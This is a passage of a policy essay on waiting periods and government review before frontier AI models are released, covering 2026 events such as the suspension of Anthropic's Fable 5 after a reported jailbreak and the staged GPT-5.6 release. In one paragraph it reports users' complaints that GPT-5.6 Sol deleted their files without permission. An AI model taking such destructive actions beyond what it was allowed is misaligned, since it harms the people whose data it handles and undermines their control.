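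Repairs complicate a fixed waiting period. Suppose testers find a serious flaw on day 15 of a 20-day period. If fixing it restarts the period, the developer has a strong reason to call the flaw minor and leave it unfixed. If the period doesn't restart, customers get a version that testers have had for at most five days. A reasonable compromise would be a shorter second period, limited to the tests that the repair might affect, with an outsider choosing those tests.

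A fixed period would also be too long for many releases and too short for a few. Holding every small update to a chatbot for a month would make little sense, so the law would need a threshold based on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. Developers might then split a large improvement into several releases, each just below the threshold.

No developer of frontier models has yet had to observe a fixed waiting period before release. The closest US equivalent is the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary framework for government dealings with developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports an objection from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who describes the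 order as requesting 30-day reviews before release and argues that it effectively created an involuntary licensing system without clear safety standards.

### Government access before the public

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under President Biden. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported at the time that officials weren't blocking releases.

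Early access of this kind doesn't reduce the advantage of releasing first, because a developer can hand over its model and still launch on the planned day, even if the government hasn't finished testing. In June, however, officials also began to restrict releases.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and offered Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, to trusted organisations. Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak that let people use Fable 5 to look for security holes. On 12 June the government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from both models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

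The suspension was a recall, since the public had already been using Fable 5 for three days. It led Anthropic to work with the government on a system that, by the company's account, detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. But Anthropic called the original jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious work than other public models did. If that was right, the suspension inconvenienced Anthropic's customers while criminals could still use another company's model.

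On 24 June, before GPT-5.6 launched, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted the model limited to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Compliance was formally voluntary, but the government had restricted Anthropic's models less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI probably didn't feel free to refuse.

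OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June and released the model to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July. The Commerce Department approved the release after CAISI did more safety tests, according to *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*. OpenAI also used the preview to fix jailbreaks that Britain's AI Security Institute had quickly found, so the delay was more useful for repairs than for testing.

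The preview didn't catch every problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that after the public release, several users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and resulted from unsafe settings. The officials were mainly worried about hacking, and a model can pass every test of whether it helps criminals and still mishandle its owner's files.

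An embargo makes every outlet wait until the same time to publish, but neither of these restrictions applied to rival developers. Between 1 and 9 July, anyone could use Fable 5, but only approved partners could use GPT-5.6. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same day as GPT-5.6. Meta's model was somewhat weaker, so there may have been less reason to hold it back.

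By August, the administration had developed a more general, voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others went through it with White House officials, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government didn't plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a review should last or which tests a model must pass.

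The US government has reportedly also asked to test new models before Britain's institute does. The order matters if the launch date is fixed. Suppose each government needs two weeks and the developer has allowed three. Both can finish if they test at the same time, but if Britain has to wait for the Americans, it gets only one week unless the developer postpones the launch. American officials may have security reasons for going first, but the request doesn't delay rival developers' releases or, by itself, add any testing.

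### Approval before release

A regulator with the legal power to withhold approval would come closest to playing the journal's part, because every developer needs its permission and can't get that permission anywhere else. In early December 2026, Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

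| Bill | What could hold up a release | Who would test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Every advanced model would need approval first | Independent organisations | Depends on how fast the testers and the regulator work |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
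| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | A model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it | Government evaluators inside the companies | Most measures start only after 18 months |

None of the bills is law, so none has delayed a release or funded any tests. But a law, unlike the accord or the requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, could bind developers without their agreement.

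The MONITOR Act would do most to change the race, because a developer would gain nothing by launching before approval. Hashim and colleagues may understate the change when they describe the Act as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. In June a company had to guess what officials wanted, whereas a licensing law could set the same published conditions for everyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could presumably launch on its own schedule unless the government stepped in, so officials would have to notice the danger in time.

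An approval system needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, in which a similar requirement would apply only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". Suppose five developers each submit a model every six weeks, and each review occupies one team for four weeks. The agency would need at least four teams. With three, it would fall behind by half a review every six weeks and have a backlog of about four models after a year.

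Companies with models in that queue would press the agency to hurry, as drug companies pressed the FDA before it had deadlines and fees. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones. But a government agency has trouble matching AI companies' salaries, and the best-qualified testers may already work for those companies.

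The industry has supported approval in principle but has been less keen on the details. Amodei would let the government block releases only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would also let the government reverse a release. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft law Anthropic circulated in October would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

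### Foreign rivals, published weights and leaks

Ball also objects that American reviews may help Chinese competitors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in the spring, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models, Transformer reported. A 30-day review would shrink that gap by between a sixth and a third. American companies could keep training during the review, so each launch would still come 30 days later, but the gap wouldn't shrink again with every release.

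The gap could also close for other reasons. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models, though it generally didn't match them. A Chinese security company, 360, has announced a hacking tool that it considers equal to Anthropic's Mythos. But the Chinese government was reportedly considering restricting foreigners' use of the country's best models, which would make it harder for those models to take customers from an American company waiting for approval.

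Published weights limit what any national rule can achieve. An American regulator could stop American companies from hosting an unapproved foreign model, but it couldn't stop people from running their own copies. Once a freely available model is as good at hacking as the one under review, the regulator has much less reason to delay release because of that ability. Until then, a delay gives companies time to patch their systems, and even a month could be valuable.

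Leaks are less of a problem for AI than for journalism. When the Observer reported Dolly's cloning, the embargo became pointless because readers already had the news. A newspaper report that OpenAI has a powerful model under review doesn't give anyone access to it. Stolen weights would be far worse than a leaked story, but a thief could take them whether or not the developer was waiting to launch. However, each trusted partner in a preview adds more people who might misuse the model or give others access.

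### Whom the gatekeeper favours

Kiernan's complaint that embargoes serve the journals applies more strongly to a government. An official might delay one company's model for a month because the company had criticised the president. That could cost the company a great deal of money, whereas a journal that withholds a paper from one reporter does limited harm.

The 2026 American system offers little protection against this. The June order let officials classify the benchmarks that determine which models need review, and gave the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public and much of the industry also don't know which partners get early access. Smaller AI companies object because a large developer that helped work out the rules knows what the reviewers look for.

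Anthropic had refused demands from the Pentagon a few months before the government restricted its models. This doesn't prove retaliation, and officials soon held back OpenAI's model as well. But because the rules are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a decision is fair or vindictive. OpenAI was also reportedly considering giving the government a 5 per cent stake, under a proposal in which other developers would do the same. The government would then profit from the companies whose products it was supposed to block, and would have a reason to be harder on any company that hadn't given it shares.

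Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism written into the law. Published tests, a time limit for each decision, written reasons and a right of appeal would help. Some details of the most dangerous tests would have to stay secret, since a list of questions about nerve agents is itself hazardous. The government could still publish how long each review took and which companies had to wait.

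### Insiders who don't have to wait

British ministers and officials used to see many official statistics up to a day before everyone else. Statisticians and economists complained that this damaged public trust, and pointed to signs that markets sometimes moved before the figures came out. The Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017. Until then, the system was unfair even though traders outside the government kept to the release time, because ministers and officials already had the numbers.

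The imbalance is greater with AI, because during a 30-day review a developer could use its new model to help train the next one, and approved partners could use it in their businesses. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build stronger ones would cover less than half that period. A rule that delays only public release could help the leading developer, since its researchers would have the new model while outsiders were still using the old one.

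On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories argued that voluntary promises cover only what the companies allow. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting this request. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight. These measures would burden developers more than a later launch date, because developers would lose research as well as sales, and outsiders would find compliance harder to check.
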